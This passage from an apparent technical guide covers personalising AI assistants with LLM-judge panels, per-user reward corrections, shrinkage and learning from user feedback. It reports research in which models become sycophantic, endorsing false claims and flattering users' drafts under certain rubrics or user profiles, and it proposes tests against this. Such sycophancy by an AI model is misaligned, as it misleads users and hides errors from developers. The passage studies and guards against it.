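Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a judge's instructions can make an assistant more sycophantic without any new human labels. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to have this effect. For each value, a language model wrote one grading rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Although nobody asked for sycophancy, the rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

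The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each rubric. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The 3-point difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. For values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. So a developer needs to check what a rubric rewards, even if it names an admirable quality.

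Telling an assistant about the user had a larger effect. The same researchers gave 14 models messages that invited them to endorse a false or doubtful claim, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement from about 22% to 29% on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

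This was a stress test with artificial users. The researchers built each message around a trait in the profile, such as expertise the user might overextend, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use. They also tested assistants rather than judges. But if a profile sways a judge in the same way, a profile-conditioned panel will be a weaker check on the user's mistakes.

Nor do judges reliably know what helps. In the experiment with plans, GPT-4o picked the plan that people preferred 67% of the time for math and 69% for trivia, but the more useful plan only 59% and 56% of the time. Its small lead over people at finding useful plans could be luck. Six reward models did no better, at 51% to 60%. (These models are now old, and newer ones might do better.)

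On trivia, plans with fewer steps were more useful. People preferred them, but the models preferred plans with more steps. A developer who let the models overrule the users on this point might have made the plans less useful.

LLM judges can also miss improvements that people notice. In the Microsoft experiment, human raters scored 107 of the briefs and rated the group with the planning tool 0.44 points higher on the first task. The LLM judge rated that group only 0.07 points higher on the same briefs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people scored the briefs with their original formatting and the judge scored plain text. Kewenig and colleagues had removed the formatting because headings and similar cues were affecting the judge's scores.

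Even a grader designed to detect sycophancy can flag too many answers. The one that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of three human raters on 275 of 299 answers. In all 24 remaining cases, the grader flagged an answer as inappropriate agreement and the majority of raters didn't. A developer who discarded every label that such a grader flagged would lose some good ones.

Overruling users is also objectionable in principle, because people are entitled to preferences that don't improve any measured outcome. Someone who wants a three-sentence summary shouldn't have to justify it. Balepur and colleagues warn that training only on what helps could have a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect. Overruling users also hides the panel's errors. If the developer had assumed that the panel was right about how to split the invented £186 bill, nobody would have noticed its arithmetic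 mistake.

OpenAI believes its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy before GPT-4o's failed update, which suggests that signals other than user approval can do so. But the company's automated tests also missed the problem. A disagreement between the panel and the user is a good reason to look more closely, and the result should depend on the evidence.

### Safeguards

The developer leaves the ten withdrawn approvals out of the invented user's training data, but shouldn't automatically turn them into preferences for the other answer, because a user who no longer likes one answer may not like the other either.

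So far, the developer has checked facts only where the user and the panel disagreed. If both prefer an answer that flatters the user or repeats a common misconception, that pair will be among the 280 on which they agree. The developer should check a random sample of those too. Even if a random sample of 50 contains no such error, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, or around 16 of the 280.

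*Delayed labels*, which the user gives after acting on an answer, help when the result matters more than the first impression. Users will mostly try answers they already like, so the software can sometimes pick one at random for them to try when both are safe and easy to try, as the experiment with plans did.

The developer still sees the result of only one answer per request, so comparing types of answer takes many tasks, which is slow with a single user. If short messages worked 80% of the time and long ones 70%, the developer would need about 290 tries of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Delayed labels are therefore better for catching obvious failures than for settling small differences in style.

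The user's approval should not be able to outweigh a failed factual check. Suppose the panel scores an accurate answer 0.5 points above one with a false claim, but the user's preference for confident answers adds 0.8 points to the false one. If the developer adds these numbers, the false answer wins by 0.3. If an answer that fails the check gets no credit for pleasing the user, the accurate one wins by 0.5, however large the bonus for confidence.

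Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a similar rule under which a heart would count only when the answer also had a high helpfulness score. A factual check can be wrong too, so the user should be able to see the evidence and ask for another check.

The developer should also limit which traits the assistant may adapt. Length, layout, vocabulary and the amount of background are fairly safe to adapt. What the user likes to hear shouldn't affect whether the assistant calls a claim true, how strong it says the evidence is or whether it points out a serious flaw in the user's plan. Tone is harder to classify. It was the most visible change in Meta's experiment, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who personalises warmth should retest accuracy afterwards.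 Withholding the user's profile when the assistant checks a fact may also help.

Rising approval with falling accuracy is a warning sign, but an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions, from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user even against the facts. Every version scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary exam questions. When the questioner kept arguing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

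Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They gave the accurate version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. But ratings of the most sycophantic version didn't differ significantly from those of the model without special instructions, so accuracy under pressure can fall sharply without a visible change in approval.

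Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and they couldn't separate people's dislike of being contradicted from their dislike of how the model did it. If the model's manner was the problem, a developer may be able to recover some approval by making corrections kinder but no less frequent.

For the invented user, the developer should run the same tests before and after each round of training. The tests should include questions with known answers, the same questions with a user who insists on a wrong answer, and drafts presented both with and without the user's claim to have written them. If the assistant gives in to the user more often after training, or praises the user's own drafts more, the developer should go back to the earlier version, even if approval has risen. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something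 was off with GPT-4o even though its measurements looked good.

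## Adding a correction for the user to the judge score

The panel's score already reflects most of what makes an answer good, such as being correct and answering the question. A separate reward model trained on the user's 400 labels would have to learn all of that from very little data. A developer can instead keep the panel's score and add a *user correction*, a term that accounts for the ways this user consistently disagrees with the panel.

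### The formula and how to fit it

For user u, the reward for an answer is

reward_u = panel score + w_1 × x_1 + … + w_k × x_k

Each x is a feature of the answer, such as its length or its number of headings. Each w is the weight this user gives that feature beyond what the panel gives it. The features can also be directions a model has learned from many people's labels, as in reward factorization. If every w is zero, the user's reward equals the panel score.

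Fitting the weights takes three steps:

1. Convert the panel's verdict on each pair into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the user will prefer answer A, judging by the panel alone. In an earlier version of the invented example, the user agreed with 80% of lopsided votes and 60% of narrow ones. A lopsided vote for A is therefore worth 1.39 and a narrow one 0.41.
2. Subtract answer B's features from answer A's.
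3. Add the weighted differences to the panel's log-odds, and choose the weights that best predict the user's labels.

In the last step, the panel's log-odds enter the regression as an *offset*, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The features can therefore explain only what the panel's log-odds do not.

The Bridge model is the closest published method. Maia Polo and colleagues rescale the judge's score and estimate the feature weights together, instead of fixing the score first. They warn that features can be hard to use with few labels, and most of their improvement came from the rescaling. Putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt did worse than either rescaling or ordinary regression. A developer should therefore rescale the panel's score first and add features only if they improve predictions on new labels.

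Fitting the correction requires pairs on which the user and the panel agree as well as pairs on which they differ. Suppose the panel leans slightly towards the longer answer in 40 of 60 close pairs, and the user picks the shorter one 70% of the time whichever way the panel leans. The user will disagree with the panel on 34 pairs and pick the shorter answer in 28 of those. A developer who looked only at the disagreements would estimate that the user picks the shorter answer 82% of the time, instead of 70%.

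### What can go wrong

A correction needs few labels because it has few weights to estimate. It might have three, whereas retraining even just the last layer of a reward model would usually mean learning thousands of weights from 400 labels. If the user turns out to have ordinary tastes, as most people in the study by Eldagla and colleagues seemed to, the correction's weights can stay near zero, leaving the panel's score almost unchanged.

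The first danger is that the correction will fit noise. With 400 labels, the weight on a typical feature has a standard error of about 0.11, so a feature the user doesn't care about will get a random weight of roughly that size, positive or negative. Ten such features add random errors of about 0.35 to the log-odds, nearly enough to overturn a narrow panel vote. So the developer should choose a few features in advance, based on the reasons the user gave for their choices.

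The second danger is counting a bias twice when the panel already has it. Suppose the panel gives the shorter answer a bonus of 0.4 in log-odds and the user's full preference for short answers is 0.6. If the correction is fitted with the panel's score as an offset, it comes out at 0.2, and the total is the correct 0.6. A developer who measured the user's preference separately and added the full 0.6 would get 1.0, and would predict that the user picks the shorter of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time instead of 65%. The same error can occur if someone replaces a judge and keeps the old correction.

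Agreement figures won't reveal this kind of bias. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated ratings of language learners' writing, built a preference for long texts into its artificial judges. None of the reliability and agreement checks detected it. It appeared only when the tutorial subtracted the human scores from the judges' scores and compared the difference with text length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. A developer can run the same check on the corrected reward, and should repeat it after each change.

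Nor will adding judges remove a bias that they all share.

Maia Polo and colleagues caution that weights estimated in this way describe associations, not causes. If the invented user's short answers also tend to be informal, the regression may attribute an effect of tone to length. This error matters only once the assistant starts writing short, formal answers, which the user dislikes.

### Shrinkage

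The usual protection against noise is *shrinkage*, which pulls each estimated weight towards zero by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is.

Take the 60 invented pairs that the panel scores as near ties. The panel's log-odds are about zero on these pairs, so simple counting replaces the regression. The user picks the shorter answer 42 times, or 70%. In log-odds, that is

ln(42 / 18) = 0.847

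The sampling variance of this estimate is

1/42 + 1/18 = 0.079

The developer also needs a *prior variance*, which describes how much users differ on this feature before anyone looks at this user's labels. Suppose it is 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of users would then pick the shorter of two equally good answers between 38% and 62% of the time. The estimate keeps a share of its original value equal to

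0.25 / (0.25 + 0.079) = 0.76

The shrunk log-odds are 0.76 × 0.847 = 0.643, which corresponds to 65.5% instead of 70%. The 95% interval is still wide, from about 54% to 75%.

The estimate shrinks less with more labels. If the user had picked the shorter answer in 14 of 20 pairs, also 70%, the estimate would shrink to 60.7%. With 168 of 240, it would shrink only to 68.7%.

The prior variance matters just as much and is harder to know. With 60 pairs, a prior variance of 0.05 would give 58.1%, and 1 would give 68.7%. Labels from other people are the best source for estimating it. With only one user, the developer can try several values and keep the one that best predicts labels the regression hasn't seen. For a regression with several features, the equivalent method is to maximise the log-likelihood, which measures fit, minus a penalty of w² / (2 × prior variance) for each weight w. On the 60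 near ties, this gives 0.649, almost the same answer.

Random errors by the user pull the observed rate towards 50%, so they can't create a preference like this one, but systematic errors can.

The correction matters most where the panel is unsure. If the panel favours the longer answer by 0.5, the correction of 0.643 reverses the prediction, giving a 54% chance that the user chooses the shorter one. If the panel favours the longer answer by 2, the corrected prediction is still an 80% chance that the user chooses the longer one. On the 60 near ties, the panel alone would be right about 30 times, and the shrunk estimate implies about 39 with the correction. Those 9 extra pairs would raise accuracy across all 400 by a little over 2 percentage points, so most of the 6-point gain in the earlier example would have to come from other pairs or other habits.

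For training, the developer needs a feature of a single answer rather than a comparison such as "the shorter of the two". One option is to subtract a fixed amount for each doubling of length, with a limit. If the 60 pairs typically differed in length by a factor of two, each halving would add 0.643 to the score. Without a limit, cutting a 400-word answer to 25 words would add 2.57, enough to beat a much better answer, even though the labels provide no evidence about answers that short.

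Shrinking towards zero treats the panel as the best guess about an unknown user. If people in general differ from the panel in the same direction, the average person is a better guess. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a method for image generation, therefore splits each user's weights as Eldagla and colleagues do, and penalises only the size of the personal departure. *PALATE* (2026) adds an intermediate level, scoring a retouched portrait as the sum of a general score, a correction for the user's category and a smaller correction for the user.

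### Calibrating a judge to each person

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) built an early and fairly complete version of this scheme, first presented at a conference in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation between a person and a technical-support assistant. Eight covered qualities such as conciseness and the choice of citations, and the ninth was about how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. A small neural network then predicted a particular person's rating from GPT-3.5's answers. Every weight in the network was the sum of a shared value and a personal adjustment.

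For the training data, 24 professional annotators each rated about 31 artificial conversations, giving 741 ratings in total. For the test, 13 of those annotators held 223 real conversations with the assistants, and each rated their own. This makes them more like daily users than most annotators are, although the researchers supplied the topics.

| Predictor of overall satisfaction | Typical error (points) | Correlation |
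|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same average rating every time | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's overall rating, calibrated to each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, same calibration for everyone | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine answers, calibrated to each person | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Calibrating only the overall rating was barely more accurate than guessing the average. The narrower questions made personal calibration useful, probably because people weigh the qualities they ask about differently. Leaving out the question about conciseness raised the error from 0.42 to 0.53, while leaving out the one about redundancy made almost no difference. The invented developer could ask the panel a few narrow questions about each answer and use the replies as features.

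The drop from 0.60 to 0.42 probably overstates how much the network learned about taste, because some annotators give higher ratings than others. In a separate test, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network each annotator's true answers to the eight narrower questions. Removing the personal weights raised the error from 0.29 to 0.39. Adjusting each person's predicted ratings without changing their order brought the error back down to 0.30. Most of the personal benefit in that test therefore came from learning how people use a four-point scale, which doesn't help predict which of two answers someone will choose.

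The two measures in the table are also hard to reconcile. If the error is about half that of a constant guess, the correlation on the same ratings should be at least 0.85, but the reported correlation is 0.35, and it is unclear why. The correlation is the safer guide to what a developer might gain.

Rescaling also explains much of the gain in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), which combined the scores of ten judges to predict ratings from 14 simulated people, such as a child and a professor. A plain average explained 49.8% of the variation in the ratings, a linear rescaling 54.4% and a small neural network 57.8%. A language model supplied all the ratings, so this is weak evidence about real users, but it fits the advice to rescale before adding anything more complicated.

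### Correcting the judge from the inside

A developer with access to a judge's internal calculations can make the correction there. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) leaves the judge's weights unchanged and adds a small vector to its hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. A linear function computes the vector for each item from that hidden state and the judge's initial judgment. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce a new verdict.

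This method is meant to make the judge match the whole spread of human verdicts. If three out of five people would rate an answer 4 and two would rate it 2, the judge should assign 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 2. The mismatch was measured with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83 in the version used. Across 14 tests, with ratings from experts, crowdworkers and website visitors, this method cut the average distance for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that only adjusted the judge's final probabilities reached 0.377. Fine-tuning the judge reached 0.338, slightly better than this method, but changed about 88 times as many parameters.

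Steering's small lead over adjusting the final probabilities may disappear for a single user. In three tests with only 100 training items, steering was clearly ahead in one, and the simpler adjustment was slightly ahead in the other two. Both methods used labelled items beyond those 100 to choose their settings.

Corrections also transferred poorly from one task to another. On seven of the tests, a correction learned on a different test had an average penalty of 0.850, compared with 0.473 for one learned on the same test and 1.096 for no correction. A correction learned from the invented user's messages may therefore not suit that user's requests for code.

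The spread of many people's opinions also differs from one user's taste. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a perfectly steered judge will output 60%, even for a user who always prefers B. Lyu and colleagues' method makes the judge a better starting point, but the developer still has to add a correction for the user. The method also needs access to the judge's internals, so it won't work with models that a developer can reach only through a company's interface.

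### Keeping track of uncertainty about the user

Shrinkage produces a single weight for each feature. *Variational reward factorization* (VRF) also keeps a measure of how uncertain the user's preferences are and uses it in every prediction. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, treat each labelled pair as a rough measurement of the user's position in a space of tastes. They then average the measurements, giving the more certain ones more weight. If one pair suggests a position of 1.0 with variance 0.5 and another suggests 0.2 with variance 0.1, the combined estimate is

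(1.0/0.5 + 0.2/0.1) / (1/0.5 + 1/0.1) = 0.33

with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.08.

The space also contains several typical tastes, each with its own reward function, and the user gets more weight on the nearer ones. If the reward functions disagree about a pair, VRF makes its prediction less confident. It takes the weighted average lead m of answer A and the weighted variance v of the individual leads, and replaces m with

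m / √(1 + πv/8)

If m is 1 and all the reward functions agree, the predicted probability is 73%. If v is 4, it falls to 65%.

On PRISM's labels from real participants, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a shared reward model. On choices between summaries of Reddit posts, VRF scored 62.9% and the shared model 60.9%. Handling uncertainty seems essential, because training without the formula above cut VRF's PRISM accuracy to 58.2%, below the shared model.

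Without such protection, a method can do worse on new users than a shared model does. On the most varied set of artificial users, the earlier method PReF was right 94.4% of the time for users in its training data but only 81.1% of the time for new ones. For new users, the shared model was right 90.5% of the time and VRF 95.1%.

The gains on real labels are small. The main tests compare VRF with a shared model but not with VRF given another person's labels, so some of the gain may come from a more flexible model. The results are also less convincing because the reward models had only 0.6 billion parameters. Even the shared reward that Eldagla and colleagues trained did better on PRISM than VRF's personal one, though on a different selection of the data.

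VRF's clearest advantage is in its probabilities. On PRISM, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. It saved 0.084 bits per pair relative to a coin flip, while the shared model saved 0.010. But simply rescaling the shared model's overconfident scores might have removed much of this advantage, so it doesn't necessarily come from knowing the user.

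### Choosing which pairs the user labels

If the user can label only 100 more pairs, some will teach the developer much more than others. In the regression, the information a label gives about a weight is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × d²

where p is the predicted probability that the user prefers answer A and d is the difference between the answers on that feature. A pair at 50% is about five times as informative as one at 95%. A pair of equally long answers gives no information about length, however evenly the panel splits.

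The most useful pairs to label are therefore those where the panel is split and the answers clearly differ on a feature whose weight is still uncertain. The panel may also be split on two nearly identical greetings, but the user's labels for those would mostly reflect mistakes.

If all five judges lack the same fact, they may agree on the wrong answer, and a user who labels only the pairs on which they disagree would never see that mistake. The user should therefore also label a random sample of all the pairs.

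The developer also has to account for uneven selection when estimating anything from the labels. Suppose there are 200 new pairs with lopsided votes and 200 with narrow ones, and the user again agrees with the panel on 80% and 60% of them. If the user labels 20 lopsided pairs and 80 narrow ones, the raw agreement is 64%, but the true agreement is 70%. The developer can correct this by weighting each label by one divided by its pair's chance of selection. Each lopsided pair had a 10% chance, so its label counts 10 times, and each narrow pair had a 40% chance, so its label counts 2.5 times. The weighted estimate is 70%. This works only if the developer records the chances and every pair had some chance of being selected.

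### Correcting the panel's average with a few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines model predictions on many items with human labels on a few of them. It can be used to estimate an average, such as how often the invented user would prefer a new version of the assistant to the old one. The developer takes the panel's average over all pairs and corrects it by the panel's average error on the pairs the user has labelled.

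Suppose the panel prefers the new version on 62% of 2,000 unlabelled pairs. The user labels another 100 pairs, chosen at random. The user prefers the new version on 52 of these, and the panel prefers it on 60. The panel is therefore too favourable by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

This removes the panel's bias, but it can make the estimate less precise. If the user and panel agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 5.0 for the user's labels alone, because the panel's errors add more noise than its 2,000 extra verdicts remove.

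The remedy is to give the panel less weight:

estimate = user's average + λ × (panel's average on unlabelled pairs − panel's average on labelled pairs)

With λ = 0 the developer ignores the panel, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as before. The best value here is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 52.8% with a standard error of 4.6 points. The panel then helps as much as about 18 extra labels would. A panel that agreed with the user 85% of the time, close to the noise ceiling, would help as much as roughly 90 extra labels.

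*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to public rankings of language models, where the website chooses which models to compare next based on earlier votes. Its method, PP-Rank, can give the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, since a judge may be more reliable on some pairs than on others. It also weights each human vote by one divided by its chance of selection.

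In their main experiment, they ranked ten models using 10,000 human votes simulated by a reward model and 30,000 further requests that only a panel of judges had assessed, with one shared weight for the judges. With the votes spread evenly over all pairs and no judges, the method correctly identified the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating votes on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judges raised it to 74%.

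Sargent and colleagues tested an ordinary version of prediction-powered inference, which ignores the uneven selection. Under one policy that favoured the leading models, its intervals should have contained the true difference between two models 90% of the time, but for at least one pair they almost never did. PP-Rank's intervals contained it at least 88% of the time for every pair.

They also prove that judges can't fully replace people in this setting. If the chance of asking people about a pair of models shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual speed as data accumulate. The exception would be a judge that predicted every choice people make, which is impossible because those choices are partly random.

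A developer could adapt the separate weights to one user by sorting pairs by kind of request and, for example, trusting the panel more on code than on personal messages. With 100 labels over five kinds of request, each weight would be estimated from about 20 labels, so the weights would also need shrinking, this time towards the single weight that works best overall.

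## Training the assistant on the combined reward and checking the result

Combining the panel's score and the user correction into one reward doesn't change how the assistant writes. The developer can use the reward to choose between the assistant's answers or to retrain it, or can skip the reward and tell the assistant what the user likes.

### Four ways to change what the user gets

| Method | What it needs from the user | Running cost | How to undo it |
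|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers | Enough labels to fit the correction | Several answers and scores per request | Switch it off |
| Editing instructions or memory | One clear statement per preference | Slightly longer prompts | Delete the note |
| Training a small adapter | Enough labels to fit the correction | One training run, then almost nothing | Remove the adapter |
| Updating the weights continually | A steady supply of replies or labels | Computing time every day | Go back to an earlier copy |

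Choosing the best of several answers, or *best-of-N sampling*, leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant writes N answers to each request, and the software shows the user the one with the highest reward. The user waits longer and each request costs more. If the five invented judges compare eight answers in a knockout, each judge makes seven comparisons in both orders, for a total of 70 judgments. At up to a cent each, these could cost 70 cents. A reward model that imitates the panel would be much cheaper.

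An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, adds two thin matrices to a large one. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has nearly 17 million weights, and a typical adapter adds about 65,000, or 0.4%. Training an adapter needs no more labels than best-of-N, because the developer can use the reward to score as many new answers as they want.

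Continual updating is the most expensive option and the hardest to undo, because restoring an earlier copy also discards everything useful the assistant has learned since then. In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) retrained an assistant overnight on the day's tasks, with a stronger model repairing its mistakes. This took about 12 GPU-hours a day for a 4-billion-parameter model and 21 for a 30-billion-parameter one. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $25 to $42 a night for one user.

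The smaller model ended with a score of 40.8 out of 100, compared with about 21 for two methods that only stored lessons in memory. But the test used a synthetic persona over four days. The score also combined task completion, efficiency and respect for preferences, so much of the gain may have come from better task skills. The score barely changed when the prompts stopped mentioning the user's preferences, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the weights had absorbed them. But the memory methods' scores didn't fall either, so mentioning the preferences may have made little difference for any of the methods.

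In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave small assistants a stream of about 2,000 research or office tasks, each with one piece of simulated feedback. After each task, the assistant made seven more attempts on a copy of the files, and a fixed copy of the model scored them against a checklist derived from the feedback. On new research tasks, a Gemma model's score rose from 21.3 to 41.2, while a method that retrieved past successes from memory reached 24.9. On new office tasks, the two methods were almost equal, at 46.8 and 45.6. The average on seven tests of general ability stayed at about 53.

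Retraining therefore seems most useful when the assistant lacks a skill. A preference for short messages can be stated in one sentence, so the developer should try an instruction before retraining.

### Learning from a user's corrections

Choosing between paired responses takes the user's time, but people reply to an assistant anyway. Jin and colleagues at Meta developed Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) to train on such replies. In the WildChat conversations, GPT-4o classified 26.5% of users' messages as another attempt at the same request with some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise.

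RLHI's first method turns a correction into a training pair:

1. GPT-4o finds a reply that asks for something better, such as more detail.
2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the answer using that feedback.
3. A reward model scores both versions, and the pair survives only if the rewrite scores higher. A further filter removes pairs of low overall quality.
4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

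The last step uses *direct preference optimization*, which needs no reward score during the update itself. For each pair it computes

lead = β × [ln(π(rewrite) / π₀(rewrite)) − ln(π(original) / π₀(original))]

Here π is the probability that the assistant now gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, and β controls how strongly the pairs move the assistant away from its starting point. The lead replaces the difference between two reward scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Before training, the lead is zero and the penalty is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the lead rises to 0.14 and the penalty falls to 0.63.

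The second method covers requests that got no correction. A language model summarises the user's past conversations as a persona. Llama then writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using the persona as context. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

Each method trains a single assistant for all users, which adapts to a user by reading that user's persona. OpenAI's o3 judged the answers on behalf of 100 WildChat users, based on their earlier conversations. The table shows how often o3 preferred each assistant's answers to ChatGPT's original ones when the assistant was given a persona.

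| Training | Better fit to the user | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting Llama model) | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| RLHI, rewrites using the feedback | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| RLHI, rewards that use the persona | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Most of the overall gain came from training that used no personal information. Rewards that ignored the persona raised the win rate by 17 points, and using the persona added another 4. Rewriting with the user's feedback beat rewriting without it by 7.6 points, and this comparison is better evidence that the corrections themselves helped.

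Ten people also compared 50 answers each without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the two RLHI assistants to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But they were judging strangers' conversations, and the comparison with the starting model doesn't separate the effect of personal feedback from that of ordinary training.

Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. This created another weakness, because a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer could end up next to a Llama answer that the user had never seen and that might not have had the same fault.

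RLHI also doesn't show what one person's corrections can do. Most of its 1,268 users contributed only a few interactions each, and training on their data worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. This is unsurprising because the test covered 100 different people. A developer with one user would need to test on that user's later requests.

### Turning a reply into a verdict and a hint

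*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns while someone uses it. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can work with files and other tools. When the user replies, a second language model extracts two kinds of information from the reply and the assistant's last answer.

The first is a verdict of +1, −1 or 0, set by the majority of several votes from the judge. A user saying "That worked" counts in the answer's favour, and a user asking the same question again counts against it.

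The second is a hint, which the judge writes only if the user says in their reply what should change. If the user complains that the assistant should have checked a file first, the judge writes a hint to check the file. The system then adds the hint to the original request and recalculates how likely the assistant would have been to write each *token* (a word or part of a word) of its old answer. A token that becomes less likely with the hint was probably part of the problem.

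The update adds the two together:

loss = w₁ × loss from the verdict + w₂ × loss from the hint

Both weights are 1 by default. The verdict pushes the whole answer up or down, while the hint adjusts individual tokens. For each of the four tokens the assistant thought most likely at a given point, the adjustment is proportional to

ln(probability with the hint / probability without it)

If the hint lowers a token's probability from 20% to 5%, the change in log-probability is −1.39. The system limits this value to between −1 and 1 so that a strange hint can't cause a huge change. When the judge offers several hints, the system uses the one that changes the assistant's likely tokens least. Picking a hint at random made learning slower and less stable.

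The assistant trains after every 16 samples, on a separate server, so the user doesn't have to wait.

Qwen3-32B simulated the users in the personal tests, playing a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The assistant counted as having learned a preference once its first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took over five trials.

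| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where training beats memory. The methods tie in the second column, which is closer to the case of a single daily user. Mem0 was faster for the student, taking 13.4 sessions against 19.2. Memory makes each prompt longer, as the researchers point out, but it needs no training server and the user can read what it contains.

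The preferences were also very simple. The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, and the teaching assistant objected to any reply under 100 tokens. Counting sessions until the style is right doesn't measure whether the homework is correct.

### The model between the user and the reward

In both systems, a language model infers what the user meant. For RLHI, GPT-4o picks out the corrections, and a reward model then filters the rewrites for quality. Jin and colleagues' rewrites improved the win rate by 23.4 points with quality filtering but by only 2.5 points without it. The filter presumably removed many confused or harmful requests, but it could also have removed a correction that only this user would want, which is the information the developer is looking for.

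*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant without a separate judge. The method gives the assistant the user's next message and recalculates how likely it would have been to write its earlier answer. If someone asks for only "yes" or "no" and complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words become less likely. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five tests, including from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A smaller Qwen model improved on two instruction-following tests but got worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. A language model still interprets the user's reply, and the personalisation tests again used simulated users.

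If the judge reverses 20% of clear verdicts at random, a good answer gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, so its average verdict falls from 1 to 0.6. More replies can make up for these random errors, but not for a consistent misreading, such as treating "Thanks, I'll do it myself" as praise. The user should therefore check the judge's reading of 50 or so replies, and the developer should set aside some of the user's direct choices for testing.

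Tan and colleagues' assistant still improved when 80% of the simulated feedback was misleading. That makes their method robust, but it also suggests that much of the gain came from practising the tasks rather than from the feedback.

### When preferences change

A user's preferences can change after an assistant has learned them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with an assistant that keeps written notes about each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the assistant asks a question before acting. If the user objects afterwards, it revises the note. For example, a user might say that they like Coke, later explain that they prefer tea when sleepy, and later still switch from tea to coffee.

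The test had four phases. The assistant learned each simulated user's preferences, attempted new tasks without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and attempted another set of new tasks. The test used 40 users in a household setting and 20 in a shopping setting. The figures are success rates on the new tasks.

| Assistant | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
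|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the assistant that only asked questions ended up doing worse than one with no memory. It was confident in its notes, so it didn't ask whether preferences had changed and kept acting on outdated ones. Corrections fixed this because the user could object even when the assistant was confident. Questions still helped the assistant avoid mistakes at the start.

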